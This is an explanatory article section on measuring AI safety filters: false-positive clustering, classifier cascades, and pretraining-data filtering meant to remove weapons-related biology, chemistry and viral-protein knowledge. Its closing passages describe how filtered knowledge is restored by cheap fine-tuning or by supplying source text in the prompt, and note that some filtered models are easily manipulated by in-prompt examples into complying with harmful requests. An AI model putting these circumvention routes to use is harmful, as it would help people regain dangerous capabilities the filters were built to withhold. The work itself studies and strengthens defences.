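If errors cluster, fewer people get flagged, but each of them gets flagged far more often. If 1,000 users each send 100 harmless messages and the overall false-positive rate is 1%, the filter will wrongly flag about 1,000 messages. If the errors are independent, about 634 users get at least one flag, and about 79 get three or more. If the errors all fall on 50 users who work in a sensitive field, those users get about 20 flags each and the other 950 get none.

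Clustering matters most when penalties increase with repeated flags. Newsroom America reports that, when a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A second flag is weak evidence of abuse if it has the same innocent cause as the first. A developer can measure how often this happens by counting the reviewed accounts with several flags that turn out to be harmless.

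### A cheap filter before a costly one

The best classifiers take a lot of computation to run on every message. The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation of the model they guarded. In a cascade, a filter that needs less computation checks every message and passes suspicious ones to a better filter, which makes the decision. The first filter can raise many false alarms, because users never see them.

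Detection and false-positive rates multiply through a cascade. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), a paper on online advertising, gives an example with ten stages, each of which catches 95% of the positives that reach it and flags 52% of the negatives. The cascade flags only $0.52^{10}$, or 0.14%, of negatives, but it catches only $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of positives. Each stage's rates must be measured on items that reached that stage. A harmless message that the first filter flags is more likely than average to be flagged by the second, so multiplying rates from separate tests on ordinary traffic would understate the cascade's false-positive rate.

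A two-stage cascade screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first filter sends 98% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones to the second filter. The second filter flags 92% of the harmful messages it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passed to the second filter | 980 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the second filter | 902 | 500 |

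The cascade has the same 90% recall as the filter in the running example, but its precision is 64% instead of 8%. People would need 47 hours instead of 363 to check every flag at two minutes each. The cascade can catch at most 98% of harmful messages, because the second filter only checks messages that the first one flags.

The average cost per message is the cost of the first filter plus the cost of the second multiplied by the share of messages escalated to it. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for $\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/10}$, or 77%, of the total cost, which matches the figure they report. With so much of the cost in the first stage, escalating less traffic would have saved little.

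They therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reuses calculations the guarded model has already made. Taking the cost of the older design as 1, their figures imply these costs:

| Design | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and replies | 1 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 1.5 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.28 |
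| Cascade with probes | Less than 0.04 |

The cascade accounts for only part of the saving in the third row. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction in compute to the updated second classifier alone, so adding the lighter first stage reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) frames the general trade-off as minimizing a cascade's error rate while the second classifier handles at most a fixed share of items. It proves that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing the error rate plus a penalty for each escalation. The error rate is a poor measure for rare harms, for the same reason accuracy is, but a developer can replace it with a weighted sum of misses and false alarms.

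If escalating 20% of harmless messages instead of 10% let the first filter catch 990 harmful messages instead of 980, the second filter would flag about 9 of the extra 10. It would also process about 100,000 more messages and, at the same error rates, wrongly flag about 500 of them. The change is worthwhile if preventing one miss justifies about 11,000 extra runs of the second filter and 55 more false alarms, which may well be the case for weapons requests but almost certainly isn't for insults.

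The numbers a developer needs therefore depend on what happens after a flag:

| What a flag does | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Blocks the user | False-positive rate on ordinary traffic, share of harmless users blocked at least once, results against people who keep trying |
| Sends the item to a reviewer | Flags per day, precision at the chosen threshold, share of harm found within the time reviewers have |
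| Sends the item to a second filter | Recall of the first filter, share escalated, error rates of the second filter on escalated items, cost of each |

A threshold that suits one row may not suit another. A filter that flags 10% of harmless messages can be excellent as a first stage. But if each flag blocked a user, someone who sent 100 harmless messages would almost certainly be blocked at least once.

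## How should a filter on training data be measured?

Suppose the filter in the running example cleans a training corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them harmful, instead of checking messages. It removes 10,890 documents (1.1% of the corpus), of which 900 are harmful and 9,990 are harmless, so precision is 8% and F1 is 0.15. Blocking 9,990 harmless messages to stop 900 harmful ones could be intolerable, but removing the same numbers of documents may be a good trade for the developer, who loses 1% of the harmless text and cuts the harmful share of the corpus from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

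### How much harmful text remains

With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the harmful share of the documents that remain is:

$$\text{share left} = \frac{(1-r)\pi}{(1-r)\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator covers the harmful documents that the filter misses, and the denominator covers everything it keeps. The same relationship in odds is simpler:

$$\frac{\text{share left}}{1-\text{share left}} = \frac{1-r}{1-f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

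This filter multiplies the odds that a document is harmful by 0.10/0.99, which reduces them to about a tenth at any prevalence. Doubling the false-positive rate to 2% would remove another 9,990 harmless documents and roughly halve precision, but it would hardly change the multiplier. The harmful share of the remaining data depends almost entirely on recall.

The bell-curve version of the filter shows what this means for the threshold:

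| Threshold | Harmless documents removed | Harmful documents left | Harmful share left | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 240 | 454 | 0.045% | 0.61 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 9,990 | 100 | 0.010% | 0.15 |
| False-positive rate of 5% | 49,950 | 25 | 0.003% | 0.04 |

A developer who tuned this filter to F1 would leave nearly half of the harmful documents in the corpus.

A filter with a high F1 can still leave a lot of harmful text in a dataset that had plenty to begin with. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) describe HarmFormer, a filter for web pages with an F1 of 0.85 and a recall of 0.81. They estimate that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, are toxic. If HarmFormer had the same recall on Common Crawl, about 0.8% of the remaining pages would be toxic.

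Developers can also examine the corpus directly. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a "data safety report card", which shows the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the corpus and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. The phrase counts are easy to interpret, but they miss harmful text that uses other words.

None of these figures measures what a model would have learned from the removed documents, so they can't show whether removing another 75 harmful documents is worth losing another 39,960 harmless ones.

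### From documents to the model

Researchers measure a filter's effect by training one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, then comparing them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtering text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the 6,178 technical terms on a blocklist. In some versions of the filter, a trained classifier then checked the flagged documents and put back those it scored as safe.

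The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of documents from the main training corpus and 9.4% from a smaller set used in the final stage of training. Adding the classifier reduced the 9.4% to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on four-choice questions about biology related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%, both with and without the choices in the prompt.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Accuracy with answers shown | Accuracy without answers shown | Average on general tests |
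|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters clearly reduced the unwanted knowledge. The first set has 868 questions, so each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way, and the differences between the filters could be due to chance. Putting back almost half of the documents removed from the final stage therefore made no clear difference to what the model knew about dangerous biology.

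The blocklist's test scores would not have predicted this. On labelled documents, it had a recall of 98%, a precision of 44% and an F1 of 0.61. Those figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the test, many of which were ordinary biology papers. In the main training corpus it flagged only 8.4% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there can't be higher than that. Its precision there could still be lower than in the test, at about 12% if 1% of the corpus were about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure precision on the corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

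The questions can also make scores misleading. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. Three other language models all answered 32% of the questions correctly after seeing only the choices. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions from the first set because a model can get them right without knowing anything about the subject. A filtered model still got 49% of the removed questions right.

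In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the classifier with the best F1 did not make the best filter. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's training data but had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. On these documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

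Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the smaller classifier. After filtering, the model's accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests. When they added Claude as a second step, accuracy on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones in the classifier test. The design may also have contributed, because if the second step only rechecked documents that the first had flagged, it could put harmful documents back but not catch any that the first had missed. The researchers don't report what share of documents any filter removed.

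F1 can also mislead when two filters classify different units. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and the token classifier had 0.89. The researchers trained models on each filtered corpus and measured their prediction error on medical papers. With document filtering, their largest model did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about a thirtieth of the computation; with token filtering, that fraction fell to a seven-thousandth. The token filter had by far the larger effect despite its lower F1, probably because it could remove medical passages from documents that were mostly about something else.

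Among similar token classifiers, however, those with better test scores made better filters. F1 on labelled text can therefore help a developer choose between versions of one filter before paying to train a model on the filtered data.

For some kinds of harm, even a filter with excellent recall may not change the model much. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a few examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity, which need no particular facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly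 concludes from the wider evidence that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for toxicity, refusal of harmful requests or niche scientific topics.

Companies publish little that would help settle this. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from an open model's training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says developers often do not report how much data they filtered.

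### Which harmless text disappears

Losing 1% of harmless documents matters little if they are a random 1%, but a filter's mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose 10,000 of the 999,000 harmless documents are in a minority dialect, and the filter removes 2,000 of them and 7,990 of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is 1%, but it has removed 20% of the harmless documents in the dialect and only 0.8% of the rest.

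O'Brien and colleagues cite three 2021 papers on cultural bias in content filtering, by Dodge, Welbl, Xu and their colleagues. Xu and colleagues warn in their title that detoxifying language models "risks marginalizing minority voices". Dodge and colleagues also found that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good text.

In the biology filter, false positives clustered around COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues checked random samples of removed documents and found an article about oil prices during the pandemic and a page about a cancelled basketball tournament. They also found a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that the classifier misjudged the exercises because they had trained it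 only on English. The classifier ran after the blocklist but did not correct these errors. A model trained on the remaining text could answer questions about the economy of 2020 less accurately without any visible change in its average test score.

HarmFormer's false positives were mostly pages that report hate or violence without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues found that in C4, a cleaned set of web pages, 0.3% of pages promoted hate or violence and 2.8% discussed it neutrally. HarmFormer catches 44% of the pages that promote it, or about 0.13% of all pages. If it also removed 5% of the neutral pages, or 0.14% of all pages, it would remove about as much reporting and education as harmful content. The overall F1 of 0.85 does not show this weakness, because F1 is 0.91 for sexual content but only 0.51 for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered pages,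 so the effect on a model's knowledge of history or current events is unknown.

Filtering is most likely to harm a model's performance on subjects close to the unwanted one. In the token-filtering experiments, removing medicine slightly lowered scores on biology but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filters for weapons information mainly hurt performance on chemistry and biology. An average over 50 school and university subjects would dilute these losses, so a developer has to test the closely related subjects separately.

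Filtering also leaves less text to train on, but these experiments mostly measure the effect of losing certain kinds of text, not of having less text overall. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the text that remained after filtering to reach the same number of tokens.

That loss could matter more as developers run short of new text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of Common Crawl with five versions of it reduced by standard quality filters. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample. Even documents with their words in random order helped some models. However, those filters discarded between 50% and 98% of the text, far more than the 1% in the running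 example, and they targeted poor quality instead of harm. The result suggests that harmless documents may be useful even if they look like junk, but it doesn't show that removing 1% of them does noticeable damage.

### Copies of the same text and the same fact

Recall by document can be very different from recall by distinct text if the corpus contains copies. Suppose the 900 harmful documents that the filter removes are copies of nine texts, while the 100 it misses are all different. Recall is 90% by document, but the filter has removed only 9 of 109 distinct texts, or 8%.

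*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates from a corpus before training, mainly to stop the model from memorizing them. Removing them before testing a filter also brings the two kinds of recall closer together. But if a lecture and a scientific paper explain the same procedure in different words, deduplication will keep both, and a model can learn the procedure from either.

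If $m$ documents state the same fact and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them survives is:

$$1 - r^m$$

| Documents that state the fact | Chance that at least one survives, at 90% recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Exact copies, however, all get the same score, so the filter removes all of them or none. A fact that appears only in copies of one text has a 10% chance of surviving, no matter how many copies there are. Paraphrases are somewhere in between. A filter with 90% recall by document could therefore remove most rare facts and almost none of the common ones. That may be acceptable if the common facts are in every textbook and the dangerous ones are rare.

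O'Brien and colleagues' labelled documents were nearly all scientific papers, but they expected the same knowledge to appear in other forms. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and trained the classifier on these too. They kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had been trained on.

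### Is a small remainder enough to learn from?

Some evidence suggests that even a small amount of missed text could undermine a filter. *DETER* reports that its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers after training to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In the token-filtering study, the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels and found that, when there were few errors, adding even a small number made filtering much less effective. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

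But the filters in these studies worked despite being far from perfect. The token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, yet models trained on the filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The *DETER* result is also less alarming than it looks. Judging by its figures, the model trained on about 21 billion tokens. If 5% of these were medical before filtering and the filter removed 99% of the medical tokens, about 10 million would have remained. That is a hundred times as many as the later training needed, yet the model had learned less from them. A model probably learns much more easily from text of a single kind at the end of training than from the same amount scattered through a corpus. Fine-tuning on medical papers may also teach a model how such papers are written,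 which lowers prediction error without adding much medical knowledge.

The answer may change with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples a filter misses. The language models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results can't rule this out for the largest models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as open questions how much data, and of what quality, a model needs to learn a dangerous capability.

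### When nothing remains

A model can also learn from related text that no one would call harmful. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of sentences. They used official records to remove every protein labelled as viral, then tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the rank correlation with laboratory results by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so about a third of the improvement remained without any labelled viral proteins. The researchers' widest filter also removed non-viral proteins with sequences similar to viral ones.

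The effect also varied between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.124 on average, but by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who saw only the average would overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model's ability to predict influenza mutations.

If the developer releases the model's weights, other people can train the missing knowledge back in. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the viral proteins they had removed, which cost at most about $80 for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues' language models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, far more than models with safeguards added after training could, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much fine-tuning would cost less than $100. The cost of computing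 is therefore a weak barrier. Finding suitable text may be a stronger one, because O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work.

A user may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such passages on its own, so a test without search may show that the model lacks the knowledge, but not that it is unable to help.
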